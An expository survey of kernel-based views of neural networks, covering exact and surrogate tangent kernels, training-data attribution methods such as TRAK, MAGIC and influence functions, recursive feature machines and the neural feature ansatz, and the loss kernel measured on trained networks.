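Domingos claims that the result makes a network's weights interpretable, because they are a "superposition of the training examples". The weights are literally a superposition in one sense, since each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of each example's gradient to them. The trained weights are therefore the starting values plus a weighted sum of these gradients.

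A sum doesn't show how much each term contributed. Suppose we add a second example to the one-parameter model, x = 2 with label 8. It also requires w² = 4, but its contribution to each change in w is four times the first example's, because both its error and its slope are twice as large. The second example therefore accounts for 0.8 of the total rise in w from 1 to 2, and the first for 0.2. The final value of 2 would be the same if these shares were reversed, so finding them requires a record of the training run.

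Even with the record, an example's share of the change may not show how much the result depends on it. The second example supplies 80% of the change in w, but if we leave it out and train to the end, w still reaches 2.

Each weight in an Inception-v1 curve detector is the sum of contributions from more than a million training photographs. A full list of those contributions would cover photographs of dogs, cars and buildings, and someone would still have to work out what the photographs had in common. It is much easier to look at the weights themselves, where Olah and colleagues found the curve laid out in space.

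### An exact version for real training steps

Real training takes steps of finite size, which the theorem does not account for. If the one-parameter model trains on only the first example, a step of size 0.1 from w = 1 takes w to 1.6. The output rises from x to 2.56x, a change of 1.56x. The tangent kernel at the start of the step predicts a change of 0.1 × 3 × 4x = 1.2x.

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) remove this error in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*. They keep the training example's gradient at its value from the start of the step, which determined the step, and average the query's gradient along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones. In the example, the training slope is 2 and the query's average slope is 2.6x, so the predicted change is 0.1 × 3 × 2 × 2.6x = 1.56x, which is exact.

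Bell and colleagues' exact path kernel turns each training step into a kernel machine whose weights don't depend on the query. A network trained for 1,000 steps is exactly a sum of 1,000 kernel machines. These merge into one if the derivative of the loss stays constant throughout training. Bell and colleagues satisfy this condition for classifiers by treating the logarithms of the class probabilities as the network's output. The usual loss on an example is minus the log-probability of the correct class, so its derivative with respect to that log-probability is always −1.

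The changing errors are now inside the kernel, because the gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the network becomes confident of the correct answer. This is partly why the single kernel machine has fixed weights.

The result has two other conditions. The untrained network must give the same output for every input, which the researchers arranged by setting the last layer's weights to zero. The kernel must also depend on whether an input is a training example, so the same photograph has one feature vector as a training example and another as a query.

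Computing the kernel requires saving the parameters at every training step and finding every training example's gradient at each saved set of parameters. For 1,000 steps on MNIST's 60,000 training images, that is at least 60 million gradients, not counting those for the query. Bell and colleagues computed the kernel for a network with one hidden layer, trained on three clusters of data points, and for a small ConvNet trained on MNIST. Using 100 points along each step, they reproduced the first network's outputs to machine precision. For the ConvNet, they used 200 points per step, and a single point per step gave a poor match.

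The kernel they found was very different from those people design. Its values did not track ordinary distance, and in most directions they grew away from the training data, whereas a Gaussian kernel's values fall to zero. Examples near the boundary between classes counted slightly more than others, probably because the network took longer to classify them correctly. Bell and colleagues concluded that most contributions to a prediction reflect an overall change in the network's internal representation. If so, listing the contributions by example is an awkward way to describe what happened during training.

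Most engineers also train on random batches of data, with optimizers more complicated than plain gradient descent. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends Domingos's formula to four of these methods, including Adam, a standard optimizer for language models. With momentum, an example's gradient continues to affect later training steps, with an influence that fades exponentially, so the formula compares the example's earlier gradient with the query's later one. Adam and a related method, RMSprop, also rescale each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients. In the kernel, this gives less weight to directions in which gradients have been large or erratic.

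The extension describes the network's output averaged over random batches, with an error proportional to the learning rate, so a particular trained network may differ from this average. The proof also requires smooth networks, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for ReLU networks, whose slopes jump during training. They interpret a network as a memory that stores information from the training examples and retrieves it by similarity. This is a reasonable description of the formula, but it doesn't identify what any particular filter stores.

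### Kernel machines that imitate a trained network

An approach that takes less computation is to fit a kernel machine using the finished network's tangent kernel, then check how closely it agrees with the network. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls such a machine a surrogate model. It needs no record of training and has one fixed set of weights, but it is not guaranteed to match the network.

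A classifier with ten classes has ten outputs, so its full tangent kernel compares every output on one image with every output on the other. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the full table would have 250 billion entries. The researchers reduced it to 2.5 billion with the trace NTK, which compares each output only with itself:

K(x, x′) = Σ꜀ ⟨∇f꜀(x), ∇f꜀(x′)⟩ / (‖∇f(x)‖ ‖∇f(x′)‖).

Here f꜀ is the output for class c, and ‖∇f(x)‖ is the length of the vector that joins the gradients of all the outputs. Dividing by these lengths gives every image a similarity of 1 to itself. The researchers fitted the surrogate's weights to the network's labelled training examples.

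They then used Kendall's τ to compare the two models' confidence in the correct class on test inputs. The models agree on a pair of inputs if both are more confident about the same one. τ is the share of all pairs on which the models agree minus the share on which they disagree, so a τ of 0.776 means agreement on about 89% of pairs. The table's third column gives the surrogate's accuracy minus the network's, in percentage points.

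| Network and data | Network accuracy (%) | Surrogate's difference | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two MNIST classes | 99.64 | +0.03 | 0.708 |
| ConvNet, two MNIST classes | 98.4 | −0.2 | 0.857 |
| ConvNet, two CIFAR-10 classes | 94.94 | −2.1 | 0.711 |
| ConvNet, two classes of clothing pictures | 97.95 | −2.2 | 0.882 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 93.07 | −0.28 | 0.776 |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | 93.33 | −0.29 | 0.786 |
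| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 93.91 | −0.4 | 0.700 |
| BERT-base, grammatical acceptability | 83.4 | −0.1 | 0.78 |

BERT-base is a transformer, so the method isn't limited to ConvNets. The agreement is good but well short of equivalence, and accuracy is a poor measure of it. On ResNet18, a kernel that takes less compute, built from the sum of the outputs, lost about the same 0.3 points of accuracy as the trace NTK, but its τ was only 0.407.

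On one GPU, the trace NTK took 389 hours to compute for ResNet18 and 1,200 hours for BERT-base. Compressing each gradient to 10,240 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves inner products, cut these times to 67 and 22 minutes. The τ for ResNet18 fell only from 0.776 to 0.737.

The kernel was most useful for tracing sabotage. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabelled them all as one class, so the network learned to assign that class to anything with a yellow square. For each test image, they found the five most similar training images under the kernel and flagged the test image if at least three of them were tampered with. This caught all the tampered test images with almost no false alarms. With a kernel computed from the last hidden layer alone, 98% of the flagged images were clean.

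When the researchers broke down ordinary predictions by training example, the highest-ranked images contributed little compared with all the others combined, so showing a user the top five can give a false impression of why the network decided as it did. They suspect that the contributions were spread out partly because of dividing by the gradient lengths, since they were more concentrated without that step.

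### TRAK and the test of retraining

A training example's contribution to a score differs from the effect of removing that example, as both the two-point kernel machine and the one-parameter model showed. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) estimates the effect of removal. The name stands for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel, where the "after kernel" is the tangent kernel at the end of training. The method has five steps.

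1. Replace the trained network with its linear approximation around the final parameters. Training the network then becomes logistic regression, a simple and well-understood classifier, with gradients as its inputs.
2. Compress the gradients with a random projection.
3. Apply a standard formula for how logistic regression changes when one example is left out.
4. Average the results over several networks, each trained on a random part of the data.
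5. Set the smallest scores to zero and shrink the rest.

The third step gives the list of scores

φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q,

where φ(x) is the query's compressed gradient and Φ is the table of the training examples' compressed gradients. Q multiplies each example's score by 1 minus the probability that the network gives its correct label, so examples that the network has fitted perfectly count for nothing.

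The inverse in the middle corrects for overlap between examples. In the two-point example, it turns the new point's similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 into 0.8 and 0. The 0 is right for the second point, because removing that point left the score unchanged.

To test the method, Park and colleagues drew 100 random halves of a training set and trained five networks on each. For each test example, they predicted the output of each half's networks by adding up the scores of the examples in that half. They then measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs across the 100 halves. The linear datamodeling score is the average of this correlation over 2,000 test examples. A score of 1 would mean that the method ranked the halves correctly by output for every test example.

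"TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale" tests the method on ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on BERT trained on a question-answering task. TRAK did about as well as datamodels, an earlier method that fits attribution scores directly to thousands of retrained networks, and used less than a hundredth of the computation on average. It is one of the clearest practical successes of the kernel view, which it uses to predict how networks would behave if their training data changed.

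TRAK's last step assumes that only a few training examples matter to each prediction. This assumption and the finding that no small group dominates could both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. Thousands of similar dog photographs can each contribute a little to a score, even though removing any one would change almost nothing because the others would take its place.

### Attribution in language models

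The most accurate recent method, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), calculates how a trained network's output would respond to a tiny change in the importance of each training example. It does this by differentiating through the entire training run rather than using a fixed kernel. The result includes each example's effect on how the network later learns from the others, which Domingos's sum leaves out.

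They tested it by removing random 1% subsets of the training data and retraining with the same starting parameters and data order. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97 when they removed fine-tuning data, while existing methods did no better than chance. The method requires a smooth training procedure, and each query requires its own pass back through training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) uses random compression to handle many queries together.

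At larger scale, researchers still compare gradients from the finished model. Most use influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an example by multiplying its gradient, the query's gradient and a correction for the curvature of the loss. TRAK's formula is a version of this. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the stored gradients much further and applies the method to a 70-billion-parameter model, Apertus-70B, with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

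On the much smaller GPT-2, where retraining is feasible, LoRIF's best linear datamodeling score was 0.343. The plain inner product of gradients scored 0.058, so the tangent kernel is of little use here without a correction for overlap. A method that recomputes the gradients for each batch of queries scored 0.394 but took 20 hours, compared with under five minutes for LoRIF.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers instead measured how much one extra training step on the top-ranked examples raised the probability of the model's response. The increase was 0.39% with LoRIF and 0.18% with the previous method. A language model rated the relevance of the top example at 2.9 out of 5 on average. The computation is therefore feasible at that size, but the evidence that it finds the right examples is much weaker than for MAGIC. The test also covered only fine-tuning, and the pretraining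 data of such a model is far larger. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) already builds on the compressed gradients to trace a model's loss of safety back to training documents.

Highly ranked examples do not always contain what an investigator is looking for. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this by training GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the queries that only the model trained with those sentences got right, then checked whether influence functions ranked the sentences highly.

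For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten examples showed the pattern. The figure was at most 35% for facts and at most 30% for reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", where an ordinary keyword search reached 100%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top examples for a fact such as Paris being the capital of France mentioned only one of the two names. Many of the apparent misses were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that the gap between influential passages and passages that state the fact narrows as models grow.

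Individual scores can also fail to predict the effect of removing a group of examples. In the one-parameter model with two examples, removing either one has no effect after full training, so each should score zero. But removing both leaves w at 1, which no method that adds up individual scores can predict. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) identifies such redundancy as a weakness of influence functions, in a study that retrained a small language model 270 times with different groups of sentences removed.

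### Which examples mattered, and what the network computes

In the sabotage experiment, the matching training images nearly revealed a feature, because anyone looking at them would notice the yellow square. Most features are harder to spot. A perfect attribution method could predict the effect of removing the ten most influential photographs of dogs without showing whether the network uses the snout, the fur or the grass in the background.

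*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) connects the two questions by replacing the query, a particular response, with a direction inside the model, such as one that tracks a harmful trait. The method then looks for the training examples that affected the model's activity along that direction. This is meant to avoid a problem with attribution from single responses, which can favour examples with similar wording over examples with similar meaning. In tests on models that had picked up broad misbehaviour from fine-tuning, the method did about as well as ordinary influence functions, and a simplified version was more than ten times faster.

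The direction has to come from another method. Kowal and colleagues take theirs from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, or from sparse autoencoders, which split that activity into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Once one of these methods has found a feature, attribution can help explain where it came from.

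## Kernel machines that learn edge detectors

Attribution can trace a feature to training examples, but only after some other method has found the feature. A kernel machine can find some features by itself if its kernel changes between fits. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) introduced a simple procedure for this, the recursive feature machine (RFM), and argued that ordinary networks learn features in much the same way.

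### One round of reweighting

An RFM depends on measuring how much each part of the input affects the prediction. For a fitted function f, let ∇f(x) be the list of slopes of the output with respect to each input number. (In the tangent kernel, the slopes were with respect to the parameters.) Multiplying every slope by every other gives a square table, and averaging the tables over the training examples gives the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

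M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

Each diagonal entry is the average squared slope for one input. An input that never affects the output has zeros throughout its row and column. The RFM algorithm uses this table as follows.

1. Fit kernel regression with an ordinary kernel.
2. Compute the AGOP of the fitted function.
3. Change the kernel so that it measures squared distance as (x − z)ᵀM(x − z), which stretches the directions that matter and shrinks the rest.
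4. Fit again with the new kernel, and repeat for a few rounds.

Suppose inputs have two coordinates and the label is the first coordinate. The training points are the corners of a square: (1, 1) and (1, −1) with label 1, and (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) with label −1. We use a Gaussian kernel, scaled so that neighbouring corners have a similarity of 0.5.

At every corner, the fitted function has a slope of 0.69 in the first coordinate and either 0.23 or −0.23 in the second. The second slope should be zero but isn't, because a Gaussian kernel's predictions shrink in every direction away from the training points. The products of the two slopes cancel over the four corners, so the AGOP has 0.48 and 0.05 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Rescaling it so that the diagonal sums to 2, as it does for ordinary distance, gives weights of 1.8 and 0.2.

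Neighbouring corners with the same label now have a similarity of 0.87, and those with different labels have a similarity of 0.29. The new kernel also predicts better far from the data. At the point (1, 3), where the correct answer is 1, the original machine predicts 0.38 and the reweighted one predicts 0.77. A second round of reweighting raises the ratio of the weights from 9 to about 61, and the prediction to 0.96.

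Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that RFMs averaged 85.4% accuracy on 121 tabular datasets. The same kernel without reweighting averaged 83.8%, and neural networks averaged 79.4%. The neural networks took 5 hours to train, compared with 40 minutes for the RFMs.

### The neural feature ansatz

Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose that in a trained, fully connected network, the matrix WᵀW for a layer is proportional to the network's AGOP with respect to that layer's input. Here W holds the layer's weights, with a row for each unit, so WᵀW shows which input directions the layer amplifies. They call the proposal the neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an assumed form from which a theory starts).

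In networks with five hidden layers trained on the 121 tabular tasks, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. In networks that classified photographs of faces, the first-layer correlation was above 0.97 on four tasks. The later journal version, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models*, extends the evidence to other architectures, including transformers.

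In one experiment, a network detected lipstick in photographs with 90.8% accuracy, but its AGOP was concentrated on the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with one person's lips lowered the accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2 points. The AGOP had correctly predicted the effect of a change to the input, which most explanations of image classifiers don't do. However, it was computed from the network's own gradients, so the prediction didn't require a kernel machine.

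### Filters and patches

In *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023), Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues adapted the idea to ConvNets. Because a filter acts on one patch at a time, they take the gradient with respect to each patch, form the gradient's table of products, and add up the tables over all positions and images. Their convolutional neural feature ansatz is that this sum, the patch AGOP, is proportional to WᵀW, where each row of W is one filter written out as a list. WᵀW is proportional to the covariance of the layer's filters, computed without subtracting their mean. For 3 by 3 filters on colour images, the patch AGOP and WᵀW are both 27 by 27 matrices.

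Beaglehole and colleagues tested this on 14 networks pretrained on ImageNet. To save computation, they checked only the first convolution in each block of the ResNets. In AlexNet and VGG13, two older ConvNets, the correlation was above 0.9 in every layer, and most of the other networks averaged above 0.9 too. The correlation was lower in ResNets with random weights, so training increases it.

The match also depends on the architecture. In smaller networks trained on ten datasets, it was slightly weaker with larger patches. It was stronger with max pooling, which keeps the largest response in each neighbourhood, than with average pooling or no pooling.

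The supporting theorem is much narrower than these experiments. It covers a single step of gradient descent from weights of zero, in a network whose output is initially equally sensitive to every position. The match is exact in this case because, after one step, every filter is a multiple of the same pattern, the sum of all the training patches weighted by their images' labels. The gradient with respect to any patch is also a multiple of that pattern, so both matrices are built from that pattern alone. AlexNet's first layer contains many different filters, and the theorem does not explain how they came about.

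### Objections to the ansatz

Some correlation between the AGOP and WᵀW is unavoidable because both contain the weights W. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a patch is Wᵀb, where b lists how sensitive the output is to each filter's response. The AGOP is therefore WᵀBW, where B is the sum of bbᵀ over positions and images, and it is proportional to WᵀW if B is a multiple of the identity matrix.

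A high correlation does not show that B is close to this. For example, if two filters read separate inputs with strengths of 3 and 1, WᵀW has 9 and 1 on its diagonal. If the output is twice as sensitive to the first filter's response as to the second's, the AGOP has 36 and 1 on its diagonal. The ratio between the two entries is four times as large as in WᵀW, yet the correlation between the entries of the two matrices is 0.997. If the output is half as sensitive to the first filter's response, the AGOP has 2.25 and 1, and the correlation is still 0.94. Strong patterns in the weights show up in both matrices almost regardless of what the rest of the network does, so the emergence of such patterns during training may partly explain why the correlation rises.

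The most general theorem of Radhakrishnan and colleagues illustrates the problem. It establishes a version of the ansatz for deep ReLU networks, assuming that the inputs are Gaussian and that the layers above the first are random and infinitely wide. The first layer's weights can be arbitrary, so the result holds whether or not that layer has learned anything.

Random starting weights also cause a mismatch, because they add a term to WᵀW that is unrelated to the gradients. In the tabular experiments, Radhakrishnan and colleagues started the first layer near zero and subtracted the starting weights before comparing the matrices. They argue that this extra term also makes the learned features worse, and that feature learning is greatest when the ansatz holds exactly. The second claim comes close to defining feature learning as satisfying the ansatz.

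Reweighting a kernel by its AGOP, as the RFM does, can still work well even if gradient descent does something different.

### Edge detectors without a trained network

ConvRFM, the convolutional version, fits a convolutional kernel machine, computes its patch AGOP, uses that to reweight every patch, and then fits again. Beaglehole and colleagues tried it with the CNTK and with a Laplacian kernel on patches.

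The leading eigenvectors of the matrix learned from the house numbers in SVHN looked like edge detectors in several orientations. These eigenvectors are the patch patterns that most affect the prediction. The same matrix also picked out the edges of objects in ImageNet photographs, which had seven times the resolution and different contents. Kernels trained on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs gave similar patterns, and the eigenvectors for horizontal, vertical and diagonal edges each responded to edges in their own direction.

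Edge detectors appeared without anyone training a network, so gradient descent on filters is not necessary to produce them. Beaglehole and colleagues conclude that the detectors come from the nature of the task and not from a particular architecture. The task may not be necessary either, because the convolutional kernel networks of 2014 learned edge filters from unlabelled patches. Edges are also the easiest case, because few smooth patterns fit in a 3 by 3 patch.

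A ConvRFM learns only one layer of features. Deep ConvRFM adds layers by drawing 64 random filters from a Gaussian whose covariance is the learned matrix, applying them to the images with a nonlinearity, and training another ConvRFM on the result. In a visual comparison of a few images, from SVHN and from a set of digits hidden in noise, each layer transformed the images similarly to the corresponding layer of a trained ConvNet. Nobody has reported anything as elaborate as a curve detector or a dog-head circuit in a kernel machine of this kind.

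### A small signal in a noisy image

Learned patch weights help most when the informative part of an image is small. In 2021 Karp and colleagues suggested that ConvNets outperform fixed kernels because they can amplify a local signal and suppress the noise around it, an ability called local signal adaptivity. Their test images contained a black or white horizontal bar, or a handwritten digit, at a random position in a larger field of random noise. ConvNets generalized far better than the CNTK on these images when the noise was strong.

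A fixed kernel treats patches that contain only noise the same way as the few that contain the bar. Reweighting the patterns within each patch reduces this problem. In a 3 by 3 patch, random noise spreads evenly over nine independent patterns, so a kernel that kept only the pattern matching the bar would remove eight ninths of the noise's variance and none of the signal. The same reweighting would work at every position, so the bar's location would not have to be learned.

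In experiments by Beaglehole and colleagues, ConvRFM and Deep ConvRFM did far better than the CNTK on these tasks. The additional layers of Deep ConvRFM raised accuracy on the noisy digits by up to 5 percentage points. The gains varied more on ordinary image collections. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for kernels and ConvNets with three convolutional layers. GTSRB contains images of traffic signs, and EMNIST extends MNIST to handwritten letters.

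| Dataset | CNTK | ConvRFM | Deep ConvRFM | ConvNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 81.38 | 85.02 | 87.28 | 84.48 |
| GTSRB | 91.76 | 93.02 | 93.02 | 93.35 |
| EMNIST | 86.01 | 86.73 | 87.60 | 88.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.74 | 67.97 | 67.97 | 64.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.64 | 37.64 | 37.64 | 29.78 |

Feature learning added 5.9 points on SVHN, but only 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and nothing on CIFAR-100. Layers after the first helped only on SVHN and EMNIST. The machines clearly improved on the three datasets where the ConvNet had beaten the CNTK, which fits the idea that they learn part of what a ConvNet learns.

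The ConvNets here were weak, however, with only 64 filters per layer and no biases. A much deeper ConvNet in the same paper reached 95.1% on CIFAR-10. The researchers kept the best of five rounds of reweighting at each depth and reported each ConvNet's best test accuracy over all epochs, so the small differences mean little. They could not easily test larger kernels, because their method of computing gradients for every patch used a lot of memory, and each layer of a Deep ConvRFM needs a new kernel table.

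### What a covariance matrix leaves open

Even if the ansatz held exactly, it would not determine a network's filters. Suppose a layer has one filter for horizontal edges and one for vertical edges, and the two filters are orthogonal with equal norm. Replacing them with two diagonal-edge filters, each an equal mixture of the originals, leaves WᵀW unchanged. But the two pairs give different outputs after the ReLU, so the networks are different.

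Beaglehole and colleagues acknowledge that WᵀW determines the filters only up to rotation and reflection. The matrix determines which patch patterns a layer can respond to and how strongly it weights them. This narrows the search for features considerably, and may be enough if one pattern dominates. But the curve neurons in Inception-v1 are individual directions within such a space, and many other sets of neurons would give the same WᵀW. In a Deep ConvRFM, the filters are drawn at random by design, so studying them individually would be pointless.

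Deep ConvRFM also finishes each layer before starting the next, whereas an ordinary ConvNet trains all its layers together. Earlier theoretical work by Allen-Zhu and Li found that joint training lets a deep network correct the features in its early layers. A layer-by-layer method cannot do this, so if an early layer discards a texture that would help recognize fur, the later layers cannot recover it.

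### When the gradients find the right directions

Even a poor predictor's gradients can reveal good features when the label depends on only a few combinations of many inputs. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2026) explains how. These combinations span the relevant subspace.

In one of their examples, the label depends on a single combination of 100 inputs, through a linear term and a fourth-degree term. Ignoring constants, a fixed kernel needs about 100⁴, or 100 million, examples to learn the whole function. But the AGOP can find the relevant direction from the linear term alone, with somewhat more than 100 examples, perhaps 1,000. A second fit can then concentrate on that direction. In simulations, the AGOP found the right subspace while the prediction error was still large, and further rounds of reweighting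 improved both.

The theorem assumes that each input is randomly 1 or −1 and that no single input carries too much of the relevant subspace. It also requires the simple part of the function to involve every relevant direction, so it doesn't cover directions that affect the label only through high-degree terms. The number of examples the second fit needs is still only conjectured.

The theory is more complete for linear predictors. Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026) prove in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* that with unlimited, evenly spread data, the first update finds the relevant subspace exactly and later updates only change the weights within it. With limited data, the errors do not build up from one update to the next, even though every update uses the same examples. The paper also cites work by Boix-Adserà and colleagues that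 derives the geometry of a trained network's features from first principles and relates it to the AGOP, a relation the original ansatz only assumed.

RFMs can also fail for reasons largely unrelated to the amount of data. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) trained RFMs to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 61. The training set contained every pair of numbers from 0 to 60 except the 61 pairs in which both numbers were the same. With a Gaussian kernel, the RFM got none of the missing pairs right. Removing one more pair at random from the training set raised its accuracy on the held-out pairs to 98%.

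The explanation is that swapping the two numbers in every pair leaves the original training set unchanged, and the learned matrix encoded little besides this swap. If the machine has been trained on 3 + 5, the swap gives it the answer to 5 + 3 but doesn't help with 4 + 4. Removing a single pair breaks the symmetry, whereas removing pairs together with their mirror images made no difference. Photographs do not follow such exact rules, so image classifiers may never fail this way. The failure does show that an AGOP can capture a real regularity in the training data that is not the one needed for the test.

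In *K-Inverse-RFM*, Pasternak (2025) found that RFMs also fell behind neural networks on arithmetic tasks when some training labels were wrong, some kinds of example were rare, or the numbers had a complicated encoding. Transforming the training labels closed some or all of the gap.

### Choosing features before fitting

An AGOP depends on a predictor that has already learned something. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* that this can be a serious limitation when the label depends on the inputs through several layers of intermediate features. Their method, Neural LoFi, selects features without fitting a predictor first.

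For each layer, it forms the matrix

C = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ,

where zᵢ is the current representation of example i and yᵢ its label, with the average label subtracted. If animals have the label 1 and vehicles −1, the leading eigenvectors of C are the directions in which activity is much stronger, in either sign, for one class than for the other. The method keeps these directions along with the one that best tracks the label linearly, passes them through random weights and a nonlinearity, and starts again on the result. Each layer therefore has a new kernel that depends on the labels.

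Dandi and colleagues derive this as an approximation to the early stages of gradient descent, with layers trained one at a time from very small weights. They compare it with other methods on a function built from hidden quadratic features. With 100 inputs and 10 hidden features, and again ignoring constants, a fixed kernel needs about 100 million examples before its predictions improve. They argue, without a full proof, that the same is true of a deep RFM. Neural LoFi provably recovers the hidden features from about 100,000 examples.

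The theory also predicts that a feature becomes learnable only when its correlation with the label exceeds the noise from limited data. On CIFAR-10, individual features appeared near the predicted numbers of examples. Kunin and colleagues had found that interpretability lacked, among other things, a theory that predicts when features appear. Neural LoFi also selects particular directions in order of importance, whereas a covariance matrix of filters provides them only through its eigenvectors. But a feature that correlates with "animal" may still be a mixture of fur, grass and brown that people would have no name for.

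Neural LoFi separated animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 better than layer-by-layer gradient descent did when data and training time were limited, for both fully connected networks and ConvNets. The researchers present it as a way to understand learning, not as a replacement for ordinary training.

### Deep kernel machines

The kernel machines that come closest to ConvNets in accuracy are the deep kernel machines that adjust their tables of similarities during training. They have a stack of adaptable kernels where a ConvNet has layers of filters, and they do not use the AGOP. *Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines* (2023) introduced the convolutional version and reports 99% accuracy on MNIST and 72% on CIFAR-100. The method required too much computation for high-resolution datasets such as ImageNet.

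The best CIFAR-10 result for this kind of machine still seems to be the 94.5% accuracy reported by Milsom and colleagues. They built their machine by replacing each convolutional layer of a ResNet with a kernel layer, and compared it with a ResNet of the same design whose widths they chose to give a similar number of parameters. The ResNet, trained with Adam, scored 0.03 percentage points higher, a difference well within chance.

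Matching a ConvNet's accuracy does not make a kernel machine easier to interpret. An RFM at least produces a matrix whose main patterns we can draw. A deep kernel machine learns only how similar examples are to one another at each layer, and we cannot identify a curve detector from those similarities alone.

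## A kernel measured on Inception-v1 and the ImageNet class hierarchy

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) measure which images a trained ConvNet treats as similar, whereas a deep kernel machine replaces the ConvNet's filters with a learned table of similarities. They change the trained network's weights slightly, thousands of times, and record the loss on every image each time. Two images count as similar if their losses tend to rise and fall together.

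### Losses that move together

Suppose we measure a network's loss on three photographs under four slightly different sets of weights. The losses are 1, 3, 1 and 3 for a terrier, 2, 4, 2 and 4 for a spaniel, and 2, 2, 4 and 4 for a lorry. The losses on the two dogs move together, with a covariance of 1, which suggests the network relies on some of the same weights for both. The covariance between the terrier and the lorry is 0.

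In general, the loss kernel is

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)],

where ℓ(z; w) is the loss on the labelled image z when the weights are w, and w varies at random. It is a kernel in the strict sense, because a covariance is an inner product of two lists of losses with their means subtracted. Most of the analysis uses the correlation, which divides K by the standard deviations of the two losses and so lies between −1 and 1.

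None of this requires the network to be a kernel machine. The loss kernel also could not classify new photographs in the usual way, because computing a photograph's loss requires its label.

### Sampling nearby weights

Many different sets of weights make the same predictions. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it changes nothing. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with such models, therefore studies the whole region of weights with low loss instead of a single point. Adam and colleagues sample from this region near the trained weights w*, using the probability density

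p(w) ∝ exp(−bL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where L is the average training loss. The setting b penalizes high loss and γ penalizes distance from w*. For Inception-v1, b is 20 and γ is 4,000. A set of weights that raises the average loss by 0.05 is then about a third as likely as an equally distant set that does not raise it. The distance penalty alone would let each weight vary by about 0.016.

Nobody can compute the covariance under this density exactly, so the researchers estimate it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a form of gradient descent with added noise. Each step is

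w ← w − (ε/2)(b∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)) + √ε ξ,

where ε is the step size and ξ is random noise. The gradient term lowers the loss on a random batch of training images, the next term pulls the weights back towards w*, and the noise keeps them moving. The researchers started 15 such runs from the trained weights, discarded the first 100 steps of each and kept 500 sets of weights per run. With each of the resulting 7,500 sets, they computed the loss on 10,000 images. The whole calculation took three hours on four GPUs.

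The loss kernel is a close relative of the tangent kernel. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, show that if the loss curves upwards in every direction around w*, the covariance is roughly proportional to

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′),

where H is the table of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures its curvature. Flat directions count most because the weights can wander furthest along them. Take two weights with curvatures of 100 and 1, and two images with loss gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1). The plain inner product of the gradients is 99, close to the maximum of 101. Dividing each term by its curvature gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the apparent similarity disappears. In real networks some directions are completely flat and H⁻¹ does not exist, but the covariance is still well defined.

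### Addition and division

If a network uses separate weights for two tasks, the loss kernel between them should be zero. The training loss and the squared distance from w* are then each a sum of two parts with no weights in common, so random changes to one set of weights are independent of changes to the other.

Adam and colleagues tested this on a two-layer transformer that had learned to add and divide whole numbers modulo 97 (keeping only the remainder after division by 97). They computed the kernel for 10,000 problems, half addition and half division. Covariances between an addition and a division were close to zero, while those within a task were much larger. On a map that placed similar problems close together, the two tasks formed separate clusters. A small third cluster contained the problems that divide zero by another number, where the answer is always zero.

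This was an easy case. Adam and colleagues gave each task its own input symbols to encourage separate mechanisms, so the weights that represent those symbols were separate from the start. The test shows that the kernel can detect such a separation, but they did not know the network's internal algorithms well enough to check whether its later layers also kept the tasks apart.

### Ten thousand photographs

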